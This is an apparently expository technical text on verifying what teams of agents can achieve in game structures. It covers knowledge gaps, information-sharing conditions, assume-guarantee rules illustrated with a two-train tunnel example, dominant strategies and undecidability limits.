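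Private starting information makes no difference to objective ability unless the goal is about knowledge. An objective strategy only has to win from the actual starting state, and with public actions no two histories from that state look alike, so the team can achieve exactly what it could with perfect information. Under the subjective reading, the same strategy must also win from other starting states, so uncertainty about the starting state matters.

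One example is a three-player version of battleships. Each player sees only their own board, but everyone hears which cell a player attacks and whether the attack hits. A nested formula expresses that player 1 can first team up with player 2, and then with player 3 to eliminate player 2 or reach a position from which player 1 can win alone.

### Finite knowledge gaps

The problem can remain decidable despite secret events during play if the state regularly becomes common knowledge in the team, meaning that all members know it, all know that they all know it, and so on. Suppose the two robots from the earlier card game play many rounds, with a new deal each time, and turn all the cards face up after each round. Nature's deals are secret, and neither robot sees more than the other, but the state is common knowledge whenever the cards are face up. All histories in the chain then end in the same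 state, so the team can plan from there as if the game had just begun.

Berwanger and Mathew call a stretch of play without common knowledge of the state a knowledge gap. They prove that the team's problem is decidable if every gap in every play eventually ends. The length of gaps is then also bounded, because if gaps that begin at some state could be arbitrarily long, by König's lemma one of them would never end. In the Turing machine game, the gap that begins after the start never ends.

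Deciding whether the team can win is NEXPTIME-complete for these games. If the team can win, it has a winning strategy that uses memory of at most exponential size, and an algorithm can construct one in doubly exponential time. These results assume that every member can observe the features of a state that count towards the goal.

Testing whether all gaps are finite takes only memory logarithmic in the size of the game, and hence polynomial time, even though Berwanger and Mathew also show that no algorithm can decide whether the players ever have common knowledge of the state within a given part of a game. They make the test possible by restating the condition in terms of mutual knowledge, which only requires each player to know the state. Comparing pairs of histories is enough to determine what one player knows, whereas common knowledge depends on arbitrarily long chains of histories.

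### Private data sharing

In the two-person relay, the team fails because Nature shows the bit to one member and not the other. Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems*, study systems in which this cannot happen after the start. An outsider may still send the team information in private, but all the members must receive it. To state the condition for a team A, take any two states s and t that no member can tell apart, and any combinations of actions α and β in which the members of A act the same way. Then:

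if some member of A confuses o(s, α) with o(t, β), every member of A does.

This is again a direct check on pairs of states and actions. For a system described by program modules, it is enough to check that every outsider's command that changes who can see a variable treats all members of A alike.

Suppose such a team follows a joint strategy from a known starting state. Then any two histories that look the same to one member look the same to all. We show this by induction. It is true at the start. If two longer histories look the same to one member, so do the histories without their last step, and by induction these look the same to all members. All members therefore act the same way in both, and the condition implies that the new states also look the same to all.

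A chain therefore contains only histories that every member already considers possible. Each member can also carry out its part of any pooled strategy using only its own observations. So if these teams know the starting state, the pooled check is correct whether the result is yes or no.

The members may also begin with different private information. The algorithm then has to track both where each history began and where it ended, which takes at most n² pairs of states in a system with n states. Pooling can still overestimate what the team can do in this case. For example, if the relay begins at a0 or a1 and only agent 1 knows which, the relay meets the condition, but the pooled coalition has a subjective ability to win that the real team lacks.

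Model checking ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete if every coalition in the formula meets the condition. For systems described by modules, the upper bound rises to triply exponential time, because writing out all the states can make the model exponentially larger.

Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues state that every system with public actions meets their condition, but this is true only under an extra assumption. Suppose the order of a deck is fixed at the start, and a player openly draws a card that only they can see. The action is public, but it gives new information to only one member of the team.

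The main application for Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues is a type of fraud against protocols that check whether someone is nearby, such as those for contactless access. A distant cardholder helps an accomplice near the reader to pass the check once, without enabling the accomplice to pass it alone later. The formula therefore needs a statement about the accomplice's individual ability afterwards inside one about the pair's joint ability now. The researchers modelled one such protocol on paper and left the implementation of their algorithm to future work.

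## Proving a team's ability from its members' abilities

Many systems meet none of these conditions. We may still be able to prove that a team in such a system has a particular ability by checking each member separately against a simplified model of its surroundings. We then have to check that the real surroundings never do anything the model leaves out. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and it grew out of work on parallel programs in the 1970s.

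Lomuscio, Strulo and colleagues (2012), in *Assume-guarantee reasoning with local specifications*, developed a version for networks in which each component reacts directly to only a few others. Their rule concerns a system's behavior, not its agents' abilities. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, adapted it to the abilities of memoryless agents, and they extended it to perfect recall in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023). The idea is that if an agent's strategy succeeds in an environment that can do more than the real one, it also succeeds in the real one.

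### Modules

Each agent has its own module, which consists of:

- a finite set of local states, one of them initial;
- state variables, whose values depend only on the current local state;
- input variables, which belong to other modules and which this module can only read;
- transitions (q, α, q′), meaning that the module can go from q to q′ when its inputs have the values α.

In every local state, a module must have at least one transition for any input values. It may have a transition from a state to itself only if it has no other transition from that state for the same inputs.

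Mikulski and colleagues use an example with two trains, a tunnel, and a controller that operates a light. Variable xᵢ gives the position of train i, and s gives the state of the light: 0 for red, 1 for "train 1 may go", and 2 for "train 2 may go". Each train reads s, and the controller reads x₁ and x₂.

| Module | From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| train i | waiting (xᵢ = 0) | in the tunnel (xᵢ = 1) | s = i |
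| train i | in the tunnel (xᵢ = 1) | away (xᵢ = 2) | s = i |
| train i | away (xᵢ = 2) | waiting (xᵢ = 0) | any s |
| controller | red (s = 0) | s = i | xᵢ = 0 |
| controller | s = i | red (s = 0) | xᵢ = 2 |

The states of the composition M₁|M₂ of two modules are pairs of their local states. At each step, one or both modules make a transition, reading the current values of each other's variables. The pair can stay put only if neither module can move. We can compose any number of modules this way, and the order makes no difference. Starting with both trains waiting and the light red, the composition of the two trains and the controller can reach 16 states.

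A module also has a repertoire, which lists the choices its agent has in each local state. A choice is a set of transitions, and an agent that makes that choice takes only transitions in the set. In the example, each choice is a single transition, so a train that is away can decide to return only when s = 0, only when s = 1, or only when s = 2.

A memoryless strategy assigns a choice to each local state. A strategy with perfect recall assigns one to each finite sequence of local states, but it must ignore consecutive repetitions, so it prescribes the same choice after q, q, q′ as after q, q′. An agent therefore doesn't notice steps that leave its own state unchanged, and it remembers an input only if the input affected its state. These strategies are automatically uniform because they depend only on the agent's own states.

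A strategy limits which moves an agent makes but not when it makes them. The outcomes of a joint strategy are all infinite runs of the composition in which every move by a member obeys that member's strategy. With these outcomes, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ has the same meaning as before. Goals may use F, G and U, but not X, since "the next step" has no clear meaning for agents that don't share a clock.

### Neighbours, assumptions and guarantees

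Two modules are direct neighbours if one reads a variable of the other. The neighbourhood of distance k around agent i contains every module within k such links of i, except i itself. We write Compₖ(i) for the composition of these modules. Train 2's neighbourhood of distance 1 contains only the controller, and distance 2 adds train 1.

An assumption Aᵢ represents the surroundings of member i when we check that member. It is a module with some states marked as accepting, and like a Büchi automaton, it accepts a run if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. If we mark all three of the controller's states as accepting, the resulting assumption accepts everything the controller can do. If we mark only the state s = 1, the assumption excludes all runs in which the light eventually stops showing 1 for good.

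An assumption can be much simpler than the modules it replaces. In an example about elections, Mikulski and colleagues check one voter's ability when a coercer may punish any voter. Their assumption describes a coercer who waits only for this voter's report, no matter how he treats the other voters.

The real neighbours usually take more steps than the assumption and have variables that it lacks. To compare the two, we take a run of the neighbours, keep only the assumption's variables, and merge some or all consecutive repetitions. For example, if s takes the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 2, we can shorten this to 0, 1, 0, 2. Mikulski and colleagues call the result a curtailment. The neighbours guarantee the assumption, written Compₖ(i) ⊨ Aᵢ, if every infinite run of Compₖ(i) has a curtailment that Aᵢ accepts. At each step Aᵢ makes in that accepted run, its inputs must have the same values as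 at the corresponding moment of the neighbours' run.

A larger k can make an assumption easier to guarantee. Lomuscio and colleagues give an example in which module 1 reads two counters, which belong to modules 2 and 3. At each step one counter falls and the other rises by x₄, which belongs to module 4. Module 4 sets x₄ to 0 once the counters meet or cross. Modules 2 and 3 alone do not guarantee that the counters ever settle, because x₄ is then an input that could have any value at any time. At distance 2 the neighbourhood includes module 4, and the counters settle as long as every module keeps getting its turn. Enlarging a neighbourhood preserves everything it guarantees, since the extra modules can only restrict the inputs of the others. However, each added module makes the composition bigger.

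### The rule

Let ψᵢ be a temporal formula without X about the variables of member i. The rule Rₖ is as follows. If for every member i of C

1. Mᵢ | Aᵢ ⊨ ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ψᵢ, and
2. Compₖ(i) ⊨ Aᵢ,

then

M₁ | … | Mₙ ⊨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(the conjunction of all ψᵢ with i in C).

In premise 1, member i plays alone against its assumption Aᵢ, and its strategy has to succeed only on runs that Aᵢ accepts. Premise 2 ensures that those runs cover everything the real neighbours can do. The user has to supply the assumptions and split the team's goal into the parts ψᵢ.

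The phrase "about the variables of member i" could refer to i's state variables alone or to its input variables as well. Lomuscio and colleagues explicitly allow both in a local specification. The train example needs this broader reading because its goal concerns the light, which a train can read but doesn't control. The soundness proof still works under this reading if Aᵢ's own variables include all the inputs of i, so we require this of every assumption from here on.

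### A condition the proof needs

Taken literally, the rule can prove something false. Suppose a member can press a button once, its only neighbour is a power supply that is always on, and the member's goal is F pressed. We use an exact copy of the power supply as the assumption. In the member's own check, the composition can stay in the same state only when nothing can move, so the member has to press the button, and both premises hold. But if a clock elsewhere in the system ticks forever, the whole system has an infinite run in which only the clock moves. The button is never pressed in that run, so the rule's conclusion is false.

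Mikulski and colleagues do not mention this case, and their proof by contradiction does not cover it. Lomuscio and colleagues exclude it in their case study of network congestion by assuming that every source of traffic acts infinitely often. A weaker condition is enough here. *Asynchronous games on Petri nets and ATL* (2021) defines a computation as weakly fair to a set of a player's moves if the player makes moves from that set infinitely often or if, infinitely often, none of them is available.

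We apply this to each member i and to its neighbourhood as a group. An outcome counts only if it is fair, meaning that if the member or the group stops changing for good, there are infinitely many later steps at which it has no available move. Moves that the member's strategy rules out still count as available, as in the condition for staying put. The run in which only the clock moves is not fair, because the member could press the button at every step but never does.

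### Why the rule is sound

By Premise 1, each member i has a strategy σᵢ that achieves ψᵢ against Aᵢ. The team uses all these strategies together, which is always possible because each one depends only on its own member's local states. Let w be any fair outcome of this joint strategy and i any member. We have to show that w satisfies ψᵢ.

First, we keep the steps of w at which some module in the neighbourhood changes its state. Each of these is also a possible step of Compₖ(i), because the modules read the same values as they do in w. If there are only finitely many such steps, then by fairness there are infinitely many later ones at which no module in the neighbourhood can move. We keep those too, since the neighbourhood may then remain in the same state. Either way, we get an infinite run of Compₖ(i). By premise 2, Aᵢ accepts a curtailment of this run. We can therefore assign Aᵢ a state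 at every moment of w so that its variables always have the values they have in w.

Next, we compose member i with its assumption Aᵢ. We go through w again and record only the steps at which i or Aᵢ changes state. Each recorded step is possible in Mᵢ|Aᵢ, because i reads the same inputs from Aᵢ as from its real neighbours, and Aᵢ reads the same values of i's variables. The member's moves also follow σᵢ, because its local states occur in the same order as in w and σᵢ ignores repetitions.

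If we recorded infinitely many steps, they form an infinite run of Mᵢ|Aᵢ. Otherwise both i and Aᵢ eventually stop changing. From then on the inputs of i are constant, so i is either always able to move or never able to move, and fairness rules out the first case. Since Aᵢ's accepted run is infinite, Aᵢ also stays put infinitely often, which it may do only when it cannot move. At those moments neither i nor Aᵢ can move, so Mᵢ|Aᵢ may stay put too, and its run continues forever.

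Aᵢ accepts the resulting run, because the run takes it through the same states as before. By premise 1, the run satisfies ψᵢ.

It remains to show that w satisfies ψᵢ. The run and w give the variables in ψᵢ the same values in the same order, and differ only in how many times each combination of values is repeated. This difference cannot change the truth of a formula without X, so w satisfies ψᵢ too. Since i could be any member, w satisfies all the ψᵢ, and the rule is sound for fair outcomes.

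The last step would fail if the formulas contained X. For example, p ∧ X¬p is true if p holds at the first moment and not at the second, but it becomes false if the first moment is repeated. *Asynchronous Composition of Local Interface LTL Properties* (Bombardelli and Tonetta, 2022) covers components whose specifications contain X. It rewrites each local formula to skip the steps at which its component is inactive, which is unnecessary for formulas that are insensitive to repetition.

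### Memory and circularity

The only property of σᵢ that the proof uses is that it ignores repetitions, so the rule holds for strategies with or without memory, as long as premise 1 and the conclusion refer to the same kind. The rule would fail for agents that count the steps of the whole system. If an agent plans to move at the tenth step, its neighbours may be in a different situation at that step when distant modules have taken some of the ten steps than when the agent is alone with its assumption.

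Arguments of this form can easily become circular. Suppose member 1 proves that it will act if member 2 acts first, and member 2 proves that it will act if member 1 acts first. Each proof is correct under its own assumption, but both members may wait forever. The rule avoids this because premise 2 doesn't involve strategies or other assumptions. The neighbours of i may do anything their modules allow, even if some of them are team members with their own strategies. So we can establish Aᵢ before we know whether any other member succeeds. For the same reason, a member can't rely on what its partners have agreed to do, which is the rule's main weakness.

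Lomuscio and colleagues also show that the rule becomes unsound if its second premise is weakened to require only that no behaviour of the system violates all the assumptions at once. Suppose one member achieves its goal whatever happens. Its assumption can then accept every behaviour, so no behaviour violates all the assumptions, and the weaker premise holds however unrealistic the other members' assumptions are. Rₖ instead compares each member's assumption with that member's actual neighbours. Lomuscio and colleagues cite an earlier result that circular rules for checking components separately cannot be both sound and complete.

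### Two trains and a light

The two trains want the light to show 1 infinitely often and also to show 2 infinitely often:

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(GF s = 1 ∧ GF s = 2).

The controller is not on the team and may give either waiting train the signal to go. If train 2 always returned as soon as it could, the controller could let it through again and again and never give train 1 the signal.

Mikulski and colleagues split the goal crosswise, making train 1 responsible for GF s = 2 and train 2 for GF s = 1. Both trains use the same kind of memoryless strategy. Each enters and leaves the tunnel when the light allows and, once away, returns to the entrance only when the light shows the other train's number. The assumption for each train is a copy of the controller with all states accepting.

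Premise 2 is immediate for k = 1 because each train's only direct neighbour is the controller, and the assumption accepts everything the controller can do.

For premise 1, we compose train 2 with the assumption. Train 1 is absent from this composition, so its position x₁ is an input that may have any value at any step. There are only seven states to consider:

| Train 2 | Light | What can happen next under train 2's strategy |
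|---|---|---|
| waiting | red | the light changes to 2, or to 1 if x₁ = 0 |
| waiting | 2 | train 2 enters the tunnel |
| in the tunnel | 2 | train 2 leaves the tunnel |
| away | 2 | the light turns red |
| away | red | the light changes to 1 if x₁ = 0; otherwise the run cannot continue |
| away | 1 | train 2 returns, or the light turns red if x₁ = 2, or both |
| waiting | 1 | the light turns red if x₁ = 2; otherwise nothing changes |

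Whenever the light does not show 1, some module has an available move, so the composition cannot stay in the same state. If the run continues, the light shows 1 again after at most five steps. The longest such sequence starts with train 2 waiting at a red light. The light changes to 2, the train enters the tunnel and leaves it, the light turns red, and the controller can then only show 1 because train 2 is not waiting. If the light stays at 1 forever, the goal GF s = 1 also holds. So train 2's strategy succeeds on every infinite run. By symmetry, train 1's strategy achieves GF s = 2, and R₁ proves the team's ability.

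We can confirm this in the full system of 16 states. Once train 1 has passed, it stays away until the light shows 2, and the controller can't show 1 while train 1 is away. The same is true with 1 and 2 swapped. So in every infinite outcome, the light alternates between 1 and 2, with red in between. Every module also moves infinitely often, so all these outcomes are fair.

Some runs of the joint strategy are finite. Suppose train 1 passes through the tunnel, the light turns red and then changes to 2, and train 2 passes through as well. Train 1 may now return, but if the light turns red before it does, both trains are away. Each is waiting for the other's number, and the controller will show neither because no train is at the entrance, so nothing more can happen under this strategy. The definition of ability excludes this run because it is finite. If we add a ticking clock to make the run infinite,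 the fairness condition also excludes it, because at every step both trains could return but their strategies rule it out.

So the rule proves here that the light keeps alternating unless the system gets stuck. Ruling that out requires a separate check. With memoryless strategies, this check is an ordinary search through the states that the joint strategy can reach, but it involves the whole system again.

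The same two trains can also make sure, in the same sense, that each uses the tunnel infinitely often, but the rule cannot prove this.

### From one undecidable question to several decidable ones

Once the user has chosen the assumptions and the parts ψᵢ, the rule requires two checks per member, and there is an algorithm for each. Premise 1 concerns a single agent, so even with perfect recall we can decide it by tracking what the agent considers possible. Premise 2 contains no strategies and only requires comparing the runs of finite automata. Lomuscio and colleagues use standard methods to build a second automaton that accepts exactly the behaviours an assumption rejects. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the assumption but is still finite.

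Mikulski and colleagues cite Dima and Ţiplea for the undecidability of the original question. Schewe and Finkbeiner's theorem on asynchronous synthesis seems a closer match for the module model, since its agents have no shared clock.

The rule is also useful when the original question is decidable but the system is large. With n trains and one controller, the full system has 2ⁿ(1 + 3n/2) reachable states, whereas one train and the controller have 2n + 3. For ten trains that is 16,384 states compared with 23, although the smaller check has to be done once per train. (These figures describe only the size of the models. The strategies above are for two trains.)

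For systems described compactly as a set of modules, He and colleagues show that the question about memoryless teams is P^NEXP-complete for both ATL and ATL*, which corrects an earlier claim of NEXP-completeness. By comparison, Mikulski and colleagues put the memoryless version of their method in PSPACE, measured in the size of the members' modules, the assumptions and the formula. This advantage disappears if the assumptions have to be as large as the system they replace.

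*Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski, 2025) proposes similar schemes for a probabilistic version of ATL, in which the environment behaves randomly.

### The cost with perfect recall

For perfect recall, Mikulski and colleagues describe their method as EXPTIME-complete in the size of the members' modules, the size of the assumptions and the length of the formula. This can't be right for all the goals the rule allows, because checking a single agent against an arbitrary linear-time goal takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, even with perfect information.

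Alur, La Torre and Madhusudan prove in *Playing Games with Boxes and Diamonds* that giving up X does not make games easier to solve. Deciding whether a player can force a goal remains 2EXPTIME-hard even when the formula's only temporal operators are F and G. In ordinary model checking, the same restriction lowers the complexity from PSPACE to NP.

Hardness proofs of this kind make the player write out the configurations of a Turing machine, and the formula has to compare particular tape cells. Earlier proofs used X to read a cell's number bit by bit. F can only express that something happens later, so a formula using it might match the first bits of a number in one cell and the rest in another. To prevent this, Alur, La Torre and Madhusudan have the player write each symbol between two numbers. In a row of n cells, the symbol in cell i comes after the number i and before the number n − 1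 − i, whose bits are written in reverse order, so the first numbers increase along the row and the second decrease.

A formula can then express that the bits of i, a symbol a, and the bits of n − 1 − i appear in this order, with any gaps. Reading from the left, we cannot complete the bits of i before we reach cell i. Reading from the right, we cannot complete the bits of n − 1 − i before we reach the same cell, so a must be the symbol in cell i.

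We can turn any of these games into an instance of premise 1. The member's local state records the current position in the game. The member chooses the next move at its own positions, and an input variable determines the move at the opponent's positions. We also give each position a twin with the same labels and let play alternate between the two copies, so that every move changes the member's state. This doesn't affect the truth of formulas that use only F and G. Premise 1 is therefore 2EXPTIME-hard for such goals, and since some problems in 2EXPTIME provably lie outside EXPTIME, no algorithm can meet the stated bound for all of them.

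To see which restriction makes the bound correct, we can apply the single-agent algorithm for linear-time goals to premise 1. Its nondeterministic automaton now has to detect runs that Aᵢ accepts and that violate ψᵢ. If b is the number of states of an automaton for the violation of ψᵢ, the combined automaton needs at most

N = 2 · |Mᵢ| · |Aᵢ| · b

states, where |Mᵢ| and |Aᵢ| are the numbers of states of the module and the assumption, and the factor 2 serves to combine the two acceptance conditions. Making this automaton deterministic increases its size to about 2 to the power N log N. The algorithm can solve the resulting game in time exponential in a polynomial of N. The cost is thus singly exponential in the module and the assumption for every goal. Its dependence on the length of the formula comes entirely from b:

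| Goal ψᵢ | States needed to detect a violation (b) |
|---|---|
| F p, G p, p U q | at most 2 |
| GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ | m + 1 |
| (GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qᵣ) | mr + 1 |
| any formula without X | up to exponential in the length of the formula |

The EXPTIME bound therefore holds if the formula has a fixed length, or if it belongs to a class for which b grows only polynomially, as in the first three rows. The third row contains GR(1) goals, which Najib also identifies as computationally easier than full ATL* for agents with perfect information. For arbitrary formulas without X, the check of premise 1 is 2EXPTIME-complete. The check takes little computation for the two trains, because each has a goal of the form GF p, for which b is 2, and a composition with seven reachable states.

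## What the member-by-member reduction cannot show

The strategies that keep the light alternating also bring both trains through the tunnel infinitely often. The light changes to 1 only while train 1 is waiting, and it turns red again only once train 1 is away, so train 1 must pass through the tunnel in between. The same is true of train 2. In the same sense as before, the team therefore has the ability

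⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(GF x₁ = 1 ∧ GF x₂ = 1),

where xᵢ = 1 means that train i is in the tunnel.

The rule Rₖ cannot derive this conclusion. It requires splitting the goal into a part ψ₁ about train 1's position and the light, and a part ψ₂ about train 2's position and the light. Neither train can read the other's position, so, as Mikulski and colleagues point out, the only possible split is for train 1 to guarantee GF x₁ = 1 and train 2 to guarantee GF x₂ = 1. Train 1 fails its check against a copy of the controller, because the light may switch between red and 2 forever while train 1 waits.

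Train 1 cannot pass its check against any assumption that its neighbours guarantee. If it could, we could apply the rule to train 1 as a coalition of one and conclude that it can force its own entries in the real system. It can't, because the controller may keep letting train 2 through instead. Train 2's agreed strategy would prevent this, but the rule does not let train 1 rely on that strategy.

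This argument also shows that, for a given split and apart from the fairness condition, Rₖ succeeds for large enough k exactly when each member can force its part ψᵢ without help from its partners. If a member passes both premises, it can force ψᵢ alone in the real system. Conversely, if it can force ψᵢ alone, a copy of all the other modules with every state accepting works as the assumption once k is large enough.

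A failed check therefore does not show whether the team can achieve the goal. If we replace the controller with one that never shows 1, train 1 fails its check in the same way, but this time the team cannot achieve the goal.

### Asking the members for more

Mikulski and colleagues take the tunnel goal as proof that the rules Rₖ are incomplete, whatever assumptions the user supplies. They are right if the rule has to produce the goal itself as its conclusion. But we may also prove something stronger and then weaken it, because a joint strategy that enforces a formula enforces everything the formula implies. This is enough for the trains:

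| Train 1 must guarantee | Train 2 must guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GF x₁ = 1 | GF x₂ = 1 | both checks fail |
| GF s = 2 | GF s = 1 | both succeed, but the conclusion is only about the light |
| GF s = 2 ∧ (GF s = 1 → GF x₁ = 1) | GF s = 1 ∧ (GF s = 2 → GF x₂ = 1) | both succeed, and the conclusion implies the tunnel goal |

The last row uses the same strategies and assumptions as the second. We already know that train 1's strategy achieves GF s = 2 against the controller. If the light also shows 1 infinitely often, it must change from 1 infinitely often, and each time train 1 has just been through the tunnel. Train 1 therefore passes its check, and so does train 2 by symmetry. Together, the two formulas imply that both trains enter the tunnel infinitely often.

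Each formula in the last row consists of a promise to the partner and a goal that depends on the partner's promise. Finkbeiner and Passing (2021), in *Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems (Full Version)*, build a whole method on this pattern. They call the promises certificates. If cᵢ is the certificate of process i and gᵢ its part of the goal, its strategy must satisfy

cᵢ ∧ (the certificates of all other processes → gᵢ).

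There is no circularity, because every process has to keep its own promise whether or not the others keep theirs.

In one example, two factory robots must both get over a crossing without colliding. Neither can guarantee this alone, since the other might enter at the same moment. If robot 2 promises to give way and robot 1 promises not to block the crossing, each can meet its part of the goal. Either robot can later receive a new strategy for its other tasks, as long as that strategy keeps the robot's promise.

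Finkbeiner and Passing prove that whenever finite-state strategies together satisfy a goal, suitable certificates exist. In the worst case, a certificate can describe its process's entire strategy. This doesn't remove the incompleteness, because someone still has to find the strategies and certificates. Their algorithm looks for solutions up to a given size, and the user raises the limit when it finds none. If the team can win only with infinite memory, or cannot win at all, the algorithm finds no solution at any limit. The algorithm also solves one set of constraints for all the processes together, so it doesn't reduce the team's question to separate questions about its members.

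### Why no reduction is always right

Suppose a program takes any finite game structure, team and goal, and makes finitely many queries about the abilities of single agents. The queries may concern any finite game structures the program constructs, and later queries may depend on earlier answers. The program then uses the answers to output yes or no to whether the team can achieve the goal.

Suppose a program reduced every question about a team to questions about single agents and always returned the correct answer. We could then decide every question about a team by running the program and using the algorithm for single agents to answer those questions. This would contradict Dima and Ţiplea's theorem that the team problem is undecidable. Every such program must therefore give a wrong answer or no answer on some inputs, however it chooses the single-agent questions.

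The member-by-member reduction must fail on infinitely many inputs. If it failed on only finitely many, we could store the correct answers for those in a table and check the table first. The combined program would then always be right, which is impossible because the problem is undecidable. The same argument applies to teams with finite memory, because Vester proved that model checking is undecidable for them too.

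In Rₖ and similar methods, a user supplies evidence and an algorithm checks it. If such a method for game structures never proves anything false, it must fail to prove some true statements of the form ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G p, which mean that team C can keep p true forever. A program could eventually find every ability the method can prove by listing all possible pieces of evidence and checking them one by one. For a safety goal G p, the search through longer and longer plans already confirms every case of inability. If the method could prove every true statement of the form ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G p, one of the two searches would always stop, and together they would decide an undecidable problem.

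For reachability goals, it is inability that no method can always prove, since a finite plan is enough to prove any ability.

These arguments concern game structures with a shared clock. They also apply to modules if the team's problem is undecidable for modules, as Schewe and Finkbeiner's theorem on asynchronous synthesis suggests.

### Checking groups instead of members

Because Rₖ is incomplete, Mikulski and colleagues add a second rule, called Part. The user divides the team into groups and supplies an assumption for each. If the members of each group can jointly force their parts of the goal against the group's assumption, and the modules around each group guarantee that assumption, then the whole team can force the conjunction of all the parts. The soundness proof treats each group as one large module.

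Part can prove the tunnel goal directly if we put both trains in the same group. Train 1 can then rely on train 2 to stay away, because the check searches for strategies for both trains at once. But the check then covers both trains and the controller, which is the entire system.

Mikulski and colleagues prove that Part is complete in the same way. They put the whole team into one group and use the composition of all the agents outside the team as the assumption, with every state accepting. The outside agents clearly guarantee this assumption, and the group's check is the original problem. For memoryless agents, an algorithm can solve this problem, but it takes as much computation as checking the whole system. For agents with perfect recall, it is the undecidable problem that the reduction was meant to avoid. Mikulski and colleagues call the rule complete only "in a rather weak sense".

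Smaller groups don't solve this problem, since Dima and Ţiplea's team has only two members. With perfect recall, we can count on an algorithm for every group only if each group is a single agent or belongs to a class for which the team's problem is decidable, such as agents ranked by what they observe. Part can then be a real improvement, because if some members cooperate closely and see much the same things, we can check them together, separately from the rest of the team.

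### Strategies that do as well as any other

We can also ask less of each member. Damm and Finkbeiner's *Automatic Compositional Synthesis of Distributed Systems* gives the example of a module that has to finish a computation but may receive a reset signal at any time. If resets come too often, no strategy lets the module finish, but we would still expect it to work as fast as possible, so that it finishes whenever the resets leave enough time.

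They make this precise for processes that all choose their outputs simultaneously in each step. A strategy s dominates a strategy t if, for every possible behaviour of everything outside the process, s satisfies the goal whenever t does. A strategy is dominant if it dominates all others, so it can fail only where every other strategy would fail too.

An algorithm can find a dominant strategy for a single process, or determine that none exists, in doubly exponential time. The method runs this algorithm on each process separately, using the team's whole goal each time. It then combines the strategies and checks whether they achieve the goal together. This check is ordinary model checking because the strategies are fixed.

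For safety goals, a combination of dominant strategies is itself dominant. To prove this for two processes, suppose that their combined strategy violates the goal in a situation where other joint moves would have satisfied it. A violation of a safety goal always shows after finitely many steps, so there is a first step after which the two processes can no longer satisfy the goal, given what happens outside them. Each process made one move in that step.

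- If process 1 could have saved the goal by changing only its own move, its strategy is not dominant. We fix process 2's behaviour as it would be in the rescued run. Process 1's strategy fails against that behaviour, but another strategy succeeds.
- Otherwise, take any pair of moves that would have kept the goal within reach, and a successful run that continues from them. If process 1 behaves as in that run and process 2 keeps to its own strategy, the goal is still lost at this step. Process 2 could have followed the successful run, so its strategy is not dominant.

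If every process has a dominant strategy for a safety goal but the combination of these strategies fails the final check, the team cannot achieve the goal, because the combination would do at least as well as any winning joint strategy. A negative result from Rₖ, however, never proves that the team cannot achieve its goal.

Dominant strategies often do not exist, and the method then gives no answer. In the relay with two members, for example, agent 2 has no dominant strategy because it cannot see the bit, and "name 0" and "name 1" each win for only one value. The proof above compares the combined strategy with all joint moves, including those that only a team with pooled observations could choose. Separate dominant strategies can therefore exist for a safety goal only if the members would gain nothing by pooling their observations.

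A process may also have no dominant strategy because it cannot predict what others will do. Suppose one of the factory robots plans to enter the crossing at step 5 if the other has not entered by then. If the other robot also enters at step 5, they collide, whereas waiting until step 6 might have worked. The same problem arises with any other step, and never entering is no better.

Liveness goals, which require something to happen eventually, cause a different problem. *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)* (Finkbeiner and Passing, 2022) describes two processes that must each send a message at some point. Waiting for the other's message before sending its own is a dominant strategy for each process, because the goal fails anyway if the other never sends one. But if both wait, neither ever sends a message, although they could have succeeded by sending at once. The final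 check detects this failure, but it does not show that the team is unable to achieve the goal.

Damm and Finkbeiner avoid such endless waiting by limiting the number of steps without progress to n. A strategy must stay within this limit whenever some alternative would. Dominance then carries over to combinations for all goals, but if n is too small, no strategy can meet the limit, so every strategy counts as dominant.

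Finkbeiner and Passing's later notion, delay-dominance, needs no limit. It uses an automaton for the goal, in which each visit to a rejecting state counts as a step without progress. A strategy is delay-dominant if, whenever it visits a rejecting state, every alternative strategy visits one at the same step or later. If the partner's message first arrives at step ℓ, a process that sent its own message immediately last visits a rejecting state at step ℓ. A process that waited last visits one at step ℓ + 1, so waiting is not delay-dominant.

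Delay-dominant strategies combine into a delay-dominant strategy if the automaton also guarantees that any failure of delay-dominance shows in some finite part of a play. Many automata for liveness goals meet this condition. But some achievable goals have no delay-dominant strategy, and whether one exists can depend on which of several equivalent automata we use. Finkbeiner and Passing report that this rarely happened with automata from standard translations.

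### Finding the assumptions and splitting the goal

For a given split, the main difficulty in finding assumptions is keeping them small. The most precise assumption for a member is a copy of everything around it. If the member fails against that copy, it would fail against any assumption that its neighbours guarantee. But the copy may be as large as the system itself, so the user needs a much smaller assumption that is still strict enough for the member to succeed. Mikulski and colleagues leave the automatic construction of assumptions to future work. They suggest dividing the agents into smaller parts, using some of these parts as assumptions, and simplifying those that are still too complex.

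Damm and Finkbeiner can construct an assumption automatically when a process has a dominant strategy. The assumption allows exactly the outside behaviours for which this strategy succeeds, and is the weakest under which the process can guarantee its goal. A process without a dominant strategy has no unique weakest assumption. For example, the robot at the crossing could rely on the other robot to stay out at step 5 or at step 6, and neither assumption is weaker than the other. Even when the weakest assumption is unique, the number of states in its automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the goal.

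These assumptions let us handle the processes one at a time. The weakest assumption of the first process becomes the goal of the second, and so on, until the last remaining assumption holds whatever the environment does. This resolves the two-message example. The first process can guarantee the goal if the second eventually sends a message, so that becomes the second process's goal, and it has to send its message without waiting. *Dependency-based Compositional Synthesis (Full Version)* (2020) also constructs strategies one after another, for systems in which some components have no dominant strategy.

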